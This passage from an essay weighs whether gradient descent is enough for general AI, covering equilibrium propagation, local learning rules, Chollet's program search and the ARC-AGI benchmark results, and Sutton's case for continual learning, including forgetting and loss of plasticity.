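Δθ = −(η/β) [∂F/∂θ at hᵝ − ∂F/∂θ at h⁰]

To see why this follows the loss gradient, let G(θ, β) be the value of F in the settled state. A small change in θ or β also moves the settled state. But the slope of F is zero at its lowest point, so this movement makes no difference to F to first order. The derivative of G with respect to θ is therefore just ∂F/∂θ, and its derivative with respect to β is just C, both taken at the settled state. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so

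d/dβ (∂F/∂θ) = dC/dθ

At β = 0, the right-hand side is the gradient of the loss at the system's own answer. As β shrinks to zero, the bracket in the update, divided by β, approaches the left-hand side. So as the nudge shrinks, the update approaches −η times the loss gradient, which is the update in ordinary gradient descent.

The information used to update each weight is often local. In a Hopfield network, a classic design in which units influence each other in both directions, the energy contains a term −w·sᵢ·sⱼ for each pair of connected units. The update for w is η/β times the difference between the product of their activities in the nudged state and the same product in the free state. However, the same w applies in both directions, so the connections have to be symmetric, which is natural for an electrical resistor but not for a pair of neurons.

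A predictive coding network can also use this method if it nudges its output towards the target instead of holding it there. For the small network above, the estimated slope for the first weight is 6/(1 + 20β), which gives 5 at β = 0.01 and 5.88 at β = 0.001. The exact slope is 6. Averaging the estimates from a nudge towards the target and an equal nudge away from it gives 6.25 and 6.002, which is much more accurate at the same nudge strength.

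E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, used the two-sided version on a Hopfield network with 13 trainable layers. It reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a similar network trained by backpropagation, but only 71.1% on CIFAR-100, where the backpropagation network reached 75.1%. Each batch of images needed 120 steps of settling in the free state and 50 more for each nudge. Training stalled unless the network had shortcuts that let some signals skip layers.

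Kerjan and colleagues then trained a 10-layer predictive coding network on all of ImageNet, the first such result for equilibrium propagation. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.23% of the time, against 12.20% with backpropagation. The network's free state takes one forward pass, and in tests on a smaller network, the nudged state needed about as many settling steps as there were layers. Both ImageNet results are modest by current standards, but this is the best evidence so far that a rule derived from the physics of a settling system can train a network on a large set of realistic images.

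### Closer to the gradient, closer to backpropagation

Equilibrium propagation approximates the gradient that backpropagation computes, with an accuracy that depends on the size of the nudge and how fully the network settles. Predictive coding also approximates it, but only under special conditions. Feedback alignment uses the true error at the output but only a rough version of it in the earlier layers. Forward-forward is not designed to approximate the gradient of the overall loss. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly on the first guess.

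| Method | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | 50 layers | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 10-layer predictive coding | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 32 layers, in three blocks | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 32 layers, in three blocks | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Forward-forward | best reported version | 26.2% | 76.2% (different network) |

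The methods that follow the gradient most closely lose the least performance. This is evidence against the idea that brain-like rules work by a better principle than gradient descent. To the extent that these rules copy the gradient, they should also share gradient descent's difficulty learning parity.

Al Mubasher and Awad reached a similar conclusion by comparing the largest published result for each family, though their literature search ended in June 2026 and missed the ImageNet result for equilibrium propagation. The methods that work at the largest scales all carry some form of error signal back to earlier layers. Rules without such a signal are far behind. A network of 6,400 neurons recognized handwritten digits with 95% accuracy using a rule based on spike timing, which biologists have observed in real synapses. A newer rule, inspired by the branches of neurons, trained small transformers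 to nearly the level of backpropagation, but only on small image datasets.

According to the review, its conclusion would no longer hold if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet dataset, or on a GPT-style language model, using comparable compute. The review found no rule that had done either. The largest gap is in learning over time, because most of the proposed rules address how an error reaches earlier layers, not how it reaches earlier time steps.

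### The hardware lottery

Supporters of these rules can reply that the comparison is unfair because it uses chips that suit backpropagation. The computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery", meaning that an idea's success depends on the available hardware as well as on its merit. Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers on a fixed schedule, which is most of what backpropagation needs. A rule in which each unit updates separately, whenever a signal arrives, leaves much of such a chip idle.

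The reply holds when the problem is speed or energy. In equilibrium propagation, a graphics chip has to simulate the network settling step by step, whereas a suitable physical system would settle on its own. E P and Srinivasan needed more than 30 hours on one graphics card to train their network on CIFAR-10, a small image collection. Direct feedback alignment may also benefit from other hardware. Lin and colleagues cite an optical device that scatters light to send errors through a fixed random table, and is much faster and more energy-efficient than backpropagation on conventional hardware.

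But a chip that carries out the same updates faster does not make them more accurate. Forward-forward is both slower and less accurate than backpropagation on a matched network, so new hardware would improve its accuracy only by making longer training or a larger network practical. The hardware lottery may have contributed to the accuracy gap indirectly, since researchers have spent decades refining networks and settings for backpropagation and far less time on its rivals. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains.

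Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, are already designed for brain-like computing. They keep memory next to the processing units and compute only when a spike arrives. On some mathematical problems that suit it, Loihi did more than a thousand times better than conventional methods on a combined measure of energy and time. It can also run local learning rules on the chip. But Al Mubasher and Awad found that developers still train large spiking networks on ordinary graphics chips and then move them to neuromorphic chips. The training uses backpropagation, with a smooth stand-in for the slope of a spike. If the lack of hardware were the only obstacle, at least some sizable networks would probably have learned on neuromorphic chips by now.

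Physical systems that learn by equilibrium propagation are at an even earlier stage. Researchers have built only very small ones, from resistors, elastic materials and other components. Kerjan and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiment on graphics chips and warn that it is unclear whether a predictive coding network could settle efficiently in hardware. They also suspect that scaling up is now limited mainly by what physical systems can compute, rather than by the learning rule.

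### Analog chips and the cost of energy

Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that analog chips could use much less energy than digital chips, which use a lot of it to make every copy behave identically. An analog chip would compute with whatever electrical properties its parts happen to have. It would need a learning rule that works without a precise description of those parts, which rules out ordinary backpropagation. The weights learned on one chip would be useless on another, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip broke. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation and suggests that this drawback may outweigh the energy savings.

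A new analog chip could learn by imitating an old one's answers, but this is slow, like teaching a person. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each train on different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also judged that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware, so analog chips would save energy but learn more slowly.

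A rough calculation suggests that lower energy use wouldn't make such hardware necessary for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at a realistic 40% of its top speed, and draws 700 watts. If we double the power to allow for cooling and other equipment, the run uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours, which cost less than $8 million at 8 cents each. Even if analog chips eliminated this expense, they would save only a small part of the cost of developing a leading model.

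If general AI took a million times as much computing, the electricity would cost nearly $8 trillion, and more efficient hardware would be necessary. So the argument from energy depends on a prediction that general AI is many orders of magnitude beyond present models, and the record of those models gives that prediction little support. Efficient chips might matter more for running general AI than for training it, since a popular model answers an enormous number of requests. But this doesn't require a new learning rule either, because developers can train a network by backpropagation and then convert it for a neuromorphic chip. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a converted network that scored 83.8% on ImageNet.

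### Does the brain approximate gradient descent?

Some neuroscientists think that the brain does something close to backpropagation. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that the cortex continually predicts what will happen next and then registers what did happen, in a cycle of about a fifth of a second. The error is the change in a neuron's activity between the prediction and the outcome. Two-way connections spread this change through the network, so that each neuron's change approximates its share of the error. This mechanism is closely related to equilibrium propagation and doesn't need separate neurons to carry error signals. O'Reilly sees that as an advantage over predictive coding, since there is little evidence that the cortex has such neurons.

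In a 2026 experiment described by O'Reilly, Jang and colleagues tested whether synapses respond to change in this way. They drove the neurons on both sides of a synapse at 25 or 50 spikes per second for a tenth of a second, then at the same or the other rate for another tenth. The synapse became stronger when the rate rose from 25 to 50 and weaker when it fell from 50 to 25. Steady activity at either rate had no lasting effect. This is hard to reconcile with Hebb's rule, because the two neurons were most active together when both fired steadily at 50.

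The experiment supports one part of the theory, that synapses respond to changes in activity. Such synapses could take part in gradient descent, but only if the changes in activity across the cortex carry the right errors. The experiment can't show that they do, because it imposed the activity from outside. O'Reilly's more general argument is that backpropagation is the only learning method known to scale, so the brain must approximate it. That may be a sensible guess for a neuroscientist, but it isn't evidence that backpropagation is enough for general AI, because it assumes something very similar.

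Almost any rule that steadily lowers a loss counts as gradient descent in Shoji and colleagues' broad sense, so it is more useful to ask whether the brain's synaptic changes follow the true gradient closely enough to train many layers efficiently. Nobody has measured this in a living brain.

*Brains and backprop*, a 2018 forum post, argues that if the brain uses backpropagation, then evolution and engineers have arrived at the same solution, and general AI is mainly a matter of improving present methods. It also argues that if evolution could have produced backpropagation but the brain uses something else, there is probably a better algorithm still to find, and general AI is further away. One commenter objected that it matters whether the brain follows a gradient, not how it computes one. Another thought that the brain's inborn structure might matter more than its learning rule.

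The first half of the argument holds up fairly well. If the brain approximates gradient descent, at least one general intelligence learns that way, and the brain is no reason to replace gradient descent. Current models could still lack something else the brain has, such as its inborn structure.

The second half is much weaker, because the success of one method doesn't show that another must fail. The post's argument for a better algorithm was that people outperformed deep learning at many tasks with less data and energy. At CBMM's panel, Hinton replied that the usual comparison of data use is between an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network, and that the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a large language model learning the same new task. He also suggested that digital intelligence uses too much energy to have evolved. If so, the brain's lack of backpropagation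 would reflect the limits of biology and would tell us little about which learning method is best for a machine.

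## Program search: Chollet's proposal to replace gradient descent

Evolution strategies and local learning rules both produce a set of weights, as backpropagation does. François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, thinks weights are the wrong thing to learn for many problems. He wants machines to find short programs that explain what they observe.

Chollet makes the case in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. The argument has four main premises:

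1. Intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Chollet defines it as a ratio between the information a system has, whether built in or learned, and the range of new situations it can handle.
2. Gradient descent fits a smooth curve to the training examples. The curve gives good answers between the examples and poor ones far away from them.
3. Many new problems have an exact structure, which a short program can capture after a couple of examples. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length, but a network that has learned to sort five numbers needs retraining, on even more data, to sort ten.
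4. Programs consist of separate symbols, so a computer has to find them by trying combinations.

If all four are true, gradient descent alone can't produce a machine that is intelligent in Chollet's sense, but it could still be part of one. The book recommends neural networks for perception, where exact rules do badly, and describes program search as deep learning's "complement".

### One puzzle, solved both ways

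Take a row of three cells, each red (R), blue (B) or empty (–). There are two examples of a hidden rule:

- R – – becomes – – B
- R R – becomes – B B

Most people would notice that the row reverses and red turns to blue, so – – R should become B – –.

Program search needs a language of basic operations. Suppose it has four: mirror the row, shift every cell one place to the right (the last cell moves to the front), paint red cells blue, and fill empty cells with red. No single operation reproduces both examples, and of the 16 two-step programs, only "mirror, paint" and "paint, mirror" do. Both programs express the same rule, which gives B – – for the new row and would also work on a row of fifty cells. The second example rules out "shift, shift, paint", which fits the first.

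Gradient descent can also be used to train a small network with nine weights, one from each input cell to each output cell. An input is 1 if the cell is red and 0 if it is empty, and an output of 1 means blue. All the weights start at 0. Training moves two of them towards 1 (from cell 1 to cell 3, and from cell 2 to cell 2), the others end up at 0, and the error on both examples disappears. But the rule also needs a weight of 1 from cell 3 to cell 1. Cell 3 was empty in both examples, so the slope for that weight was always zero and the weight never changed. The network therefore outputs an empty row for – – R.

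This comparison is a bit unfair because the programming language already contained "mirror", which is most of the answer, while the network started with nothing. A network with mirroring built in would also need very few examples, and a network trained on thousands of other puzzles might too. Some of the data efficiency of program search comes from people putting the right operations into the language.

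### Too many programs

Real puzzles need a larger language and longer programs. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps, 10 billion of five steps and 10²⁰ of ten steps. A computer that tests a million programs a second would take under three hours to test all the five-step programs and about three million years to test all the ten-step ones.

This count covers only programs in which each step works on the result of the step before. If a step can use the original input or any earlier result, the tenth step has ten possible inputs, the ninth has nine, and so on. That multiplies the number of ten-step programs by another 3.6 million. Chollet calls this combinatorial explosion the main obstacle to program search, and it explains why the method has so far produced only very short programs.

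Chollet's remedy is to have a neural network guide the search. If the network could narrow the choice at each step from 100 operations to the five most promising, the number of ten-step programs to check would fall from 10²⁰ to about 9.8 million, which would take ten seconds. But the network has to be accurate. If its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time, they will include it at all ten steps in only 35% of cases.

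*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares such a network to a map of the Paris metro, which lets a traveler guess the right direction without checking every route. (Mike Knoop is an entrepreneur who works with Chollet.) The network could map the possible grids, so that a line from the starting grid to the target passes near useful intermediate grids. Or it could map the possible programs and direct the search to a promising region. In either case, developers would train the network by gradient descent, so this version of the proposal keeps gradient descent and adds program search to it.

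### Ndea and "symbolic descent"

Chollet and Knoop announced a company, Ndea, in January 2025 to develop the idea. Chollet gave it a "small but real chance" of a breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea has a team of 15, according to its profile at the investor Y Combinator. In its launch statement (2025), Ndea called program synthesis and deep learning "equally important" and compared the state of program synthesis to that of deep learning around 2012.

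By March 2026 Chollet was more ambitious. In a podcast interview that Ndea quoted the following week, he said the company was trying to build an "alternative to Deep Learning itself", based on something "we call Symbolic Descent".

The name suggests a method that improves a program step by step, as gradient descent improves weights. Such a method would need a way to score unfinished programs, such as counting correct cells. In the first example of the row puzzle, mirroring alone raises that count from one to two, but painting alone leaves it at one, even though painting is half of the solution. On parity, a partly correct answer gets no credit, so scores like these would give the method no more guidance than gradient descent has.

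Ndea may have a good answer to this, but its posts from January to mid-2026 contain no algorithm, code or test result for symbolic descent. Most of them promote podcasts about other people's research. In a February post, the company advertised a job for someone with experience using deep learning or reinforcement learning in search, so it evidently still had a use for neural networks.

The closest published work with an Ndea co-author uses gradient descent. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues trained a network to invent its own programming language and a second network to run the programs. Because the second network has usable slopes, the system can guess a program and then improve it by gradient descent while working on a new task. It did better than several other neural methods on tasks that required new combinations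 of familiar parts. This weakens the fourth premise, since gradient descent can search for programs if the language is designed for it.

### The fall of Chollet's own benchmark

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles to measure the kind of intelligence he had defined. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires knowledge beyond basics such as counting and simple geometry. People find most of them easy.

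Chollet's book estimates that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and early 2025, while the scores of models without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to around 10% on the puzzles. Program search did better for a long time. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 19% by brute force, and the brute-force entries combined would have solved nearly half the puzzles.

In October 2024 Knoop and Chollet introduced their strategy by writing that "Deep learning is not enough to beat ARC Prize", the contest they run. Chollet made a broader claim about program search, that "we have to merge it with modern ML to get to general AI". Knoop predicted that the solution would come from an outsider rather than a commercial laboratory training massive models.

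Two months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He reasonably did not credit the result to scale alone, because o3 used a great deal of computing on each puzzle before answering. But o3 was a neural network from a commercial laboratory, and Knoop had predicted that such a system would not win.

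ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning and are harder to solve by brute force. People took five minutes on average. In the paper introducing it, Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for o3, and the book predicted that AI would need "something beyond current TTA techniques". TTA, or test-time adaptation, includes searching for an answer during the test and adjusting the weights on the puzzle's own examples, usually by gradient descent. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's winning score, under tight hardware limits, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

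ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring, which compares the number of actions taken on each level with the number needed by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best model scored 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

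GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, Faisal reports. Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets long. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar jump for an older model.

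The distinction Constantin (2026) draws in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* matters little for Chollet's argument, because neither the standard setup nor the adapted one changes how the model learned its weights. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, since they all get the same one. The adapted setup is arguably closer to the human test, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

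### Does writing code count as program search?

Some of the successful systems clearly search for programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and ran them on the examples to see which worked. This method scored 43%. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of programs, and Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

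In the end nobody needed 100 million programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open language model independently write and test programs, and another agent inspects their work and revises the answers. The contest allows twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. Each run has 240 puzzles, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, which leaves three minutes per puzzle. A large language model can't write anywhere near 100 million programs in that time, so it has to make good guesses.

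Zeng and colleagues did something similar for ARC-AGI-3. Their software has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude models, the software scored about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights.

GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, is a borderline case of program synthesis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning. These notes look a lot like programs, but Chollet's book treats written reasoning as a form of search and reserves "program synthesis" for symbolic programs that a computer can check. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic models of the world for years, found the notes "extraordinarily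 vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

Chollet was right that models would benefit from working on a new problem for a while. They improved enormously once they could, and writing and testing programs is one of the best ways to do it. But the programs came from neural networks trained by gradient descent. Even if gradient descent can't follow a slope to the right program, it may still be enough, because it can train a model that writes programs, as GPT-5 did for parity.

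Search without a neural network remains far behind. Case and Danger built such a system, which evolves programs and selects for those that describe the examples most briefly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two approaches seem to complement each other, as Chollet expected.

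### What the argument from efficiency supports

Chollet's main reply to results like o3's is that present methods work but waste resources. He compared o3 to "cracking a code with a supercomputer", and the book calls deep learning "terribly inefficient" because gradient descent needs many orders of magnitude more data than people do. The first criticism is about the computing used on each new problem, and the second is about the data used in training.

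Computing costs have fallen quickly. If each of the contest's four chips rents for about 70 cents an hour, a full run of Frieder's system costs at most $34, or 14 cents per puzzle.

| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% | about $200 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, high computing | 87.5% | over $20,000 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Frieder | 87.2% | about $0.14 per puzzle |
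| ARC-AGI-2 | Case and Danger | 13.3% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the change from o3 to Frieder is too large for this difference to matter much. The price of a good result fell more than a thousandfold in two years, even though the test was harder. Case and Danger's system is thousands of times cheaper still, which suggests that program search can save money, though it doesn't help with the puzzles the system can't solve.

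The complaint about data is stronger. A leading model is trained on vastly more text than any person could read, and none of the ARC-AGI results change that. It is less clear how much of this is due to gradient descent. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Models trained by gradient descent can evidently learn more from a small collection of puzzles than the results of large language models suggested.

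Whether models learn less efficiently than people also depends on what is compared. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to Hinton's suggestion of giving an educated person and a trained model the same new task. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. On that measure it already learns new games more efficiently than people do, although it was first trained on far more text than a person reads.

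Chollet could answer that the reading is central, since his definition of intelligence measures what a system can do relative to what it was given. ARC Prize likewise defines general AI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, inefficient training could disqualify a machine that does every job as well as people. Knoop acknowledged in 2024 that the case for scaling deep learning assumes a definition based on skill rather than on the ability to learn skills. But if the standard is the work a system can do, needing a lot of training data is a drawback that would rule out general AI only if some of that work required more data than anyone could supply.

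Passing ARC-AGI doesn't rule that out. Chollet warns that developers who aim at one measure tend to find a shortcut that improves the measure and little else, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Failing a test that people find easy is good evidence that a model is missing something, but passing is weaker evidence that it has everything it needs. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, and current models may do badly on it. Models also did badly at first on each earlier version, and the ones that later did well had still learned by gradient descent.

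## Continual learning: Sutton's objection to present training

A model's weights don't change when it works out the rules of a new ARC-AGI-3 game. Unless somebody saves its notes, it will have to work out the rules again the next time it plays. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks such a system lacks most of what makes up intelligence.

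He explained why in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. In Sutton's view, an intelligent agent acts, sees what happens, receives rewards, and uses this experience to act better for as long as it exists. A language model learns what people said in various situations. It has no goal in the world, because predicting the next word doesn't change the world. The model also doesn't adjust when a user's reply is unexpected.

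Sutton also relies on what he calls the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. So nobody can teach a model everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues. Today's models have to keep such information in their input, but in a system that learned continually, Sutton said, "it just goes into the weights".

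Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton complained that language models' "weights never change". Javed accepted pretraining but objected to stopping there. That is milder than what Sutton said in 2025, that training without a goal was starting in the wrong place.

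Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but they mostly don't, because a network that keeps training tends to lose what it has learned and, eventually, its ability to learn.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers described it in 1989. It can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose a model predicts the price of a lunch by adding one weight for the drink and one for the sandwich. The drink costs $1 and the sandwich costs $5, and both weights start at 0.

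- **Task 1:** every receipt shows a drink and a sandwich for $6. The two weights always have the same slope, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at $3 each. The prediction of $6 is correct.
- **Task 2:** every receipt shows a drink alone for $1. The slope for the sandwich weight is zero, so only the drink weight moves, from $3 to $1. This prediction is now correct too.
- **Task 1 again:** the model predicts $1 + $3 = $4 for a lunch that costs $6.

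Weights of $1 and $5 would have worked for both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if it trains on both kinds of receipt together. The model forgot because the second task's loss didn't depend on the price of a full lunch. In pretraining, developers can avoid this by shuffling the text, but an agent that learns during use gets its experience in the order it happens. Javed says updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knew.

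*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces several remedies to work from 2016 and 2017. Developers can keep some old examples and mix them with new ones, penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or add new units for new tasks. All three can be used with gradient descent. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual-learning methods at Bosch, where machines produce too much sensor data to keep. Across 25 product configurations introduced over five years, the methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. Predicting when machines need maintenance is a narrow task, so this is weak evidence about a general agent.

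Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Part of the cure is to give every weight its own step size and learn those step sizes from experience. In the lunch example, if the drink weight had moved a fifth as fast as the sandwich weight, the first task would have ended at $1 and $5, and the second would not have changed either weight. I chose that ratio knowing the answer, but a real system would have to learn it.

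Javed doubts that developers could apply such algorithms to an existing language model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. Sutton hopes to put the parts together in the next couple of years, so for large models this solution is still only planned. Replacing backpropagation wouldn't by itself prevent forgetting, since models tuned by evolution strategies can forget too.

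### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated this with thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two categories of ImageNet pictures, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 pictures 250 times, took a test on 200 new ones, and moved on to another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, and each test covered only the current pair, so falling scores meant that the network was learning less well.

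The networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint of the same work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

The failure was more severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk over about 3 million training steps, but then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although its surroundings hadn't changed. Forgetting was partly responsible, since the robot lost a way of walking that had worked, but it also couldn't relearn to walk. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so they wouldn't see the collapse.

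One cause is that units "die". A common type of unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs 0. If training makes the input negative for every example, the unit always outputs 0. The slope for every weight leading into it is then also 0, so gradient descent stops changing those weights. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels rearranged, up to a quarter of the units died. With the popular optimizer Adam, about 60% died. The weights also grew larger, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more alike.

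### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy keeps the ordinary gradient step and adds a slow replacement of units that contribute little. After each update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. Measure each unit's contribution by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
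2. Update the unit's long-run score, which is 0.99 times its old score plus 0.01 times its current contribution.
3. Count the units that have passed a minimum age, multiply by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, pick the lowest-scoring unit of sufficient age. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights, score and age to 0, and subtract 1 from the total.

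With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the total grows by about 0.005 per update, so the layer gets one new unit roughly every 200 updates. The new unit's outgoing weights are 0, so it doesn't change the network's output at first. But its random incoming weights make it respond to the data, so gradient descent can start to adjust the outgoing weights if the unit is useful. The minimum age gives the unit time to become useful before it can be replaced.

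Continual backpropagation was the best method on the ImageNet pairs. On the 5,000th task, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the pictures, while a new network needed about 125, so its earlier training was still helping. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher than the new network's. In another test, a network had to recognize 5 categories of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier pictures still available. Under ordinary training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100 categories. Continual backpropagation eliminated that gap. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, the simulated robot kept improving for all 50 million steps.

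The paper's abstract concludes that "methods based on gradient descent are not enough" and that lasting learning needs a random component, but one of the paper's own results counts against this. L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet pairs, and performance kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. This method is gradient descent on a slightly different loss, with no random replacement of units. On the rearranged digits, however, it only slowed the decline, and in the robot it kept the weights so small that it prevented the robot from learning a good way of walking. Random replacement clearly helps, but the evidence that it is necessary is mixed. The paper's closing discussion is more careful than the abstract and describes the problem as "not intrinsic to deep learning".

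Continual backpropagation doesn't address forgetting. A unit's score depends on recent data, so the algorithm may well replace a unit that was important for an old task.

### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. The models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents individual tokens.

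All of the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights did so after the seventh. Three of the smaller models also declined when the eight languages were mixed together from the start, so sudden changes in the data aren't the only cause. But the effects were small, and the largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it declined.

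They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. For a trillion weights it would give about 540 trillion tokens, about 86 times the size of the whole text collection used in the study. An extrapolation that far beyond the largest model tested is little more than a guess, but it gives no reason to think that large models are about to stop learning. The danger could be greater for an agent that learns from each experience, because it would change its weights far more often than these models, which were updated once per half a million tokens.

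### Learning without changing the weights

Language models can also learn from their input while their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and it became prominent in 2020. If a user pastes in a $6 receipt for a drink and a sandwich and a $1 receipt for a drink, the model can work out that a sandwich costs $5. The second receipt doesn't overwrite the first, because both are still in the input.

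This works because the model uses the preceding words to calculate each new one, so the same weights give different answers after different text. Gradient descent produced this ability during pretraining, because a model that can pick up patterns from the beginning of a document predicts the rest better.

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so developers also let agents write notes and read them later. *Continual Learning Exam* puts all these kinds of learning into one formula:

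(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the agent has stored outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates them. Sutton wants experience to change θ. Most of today's agents change only s.

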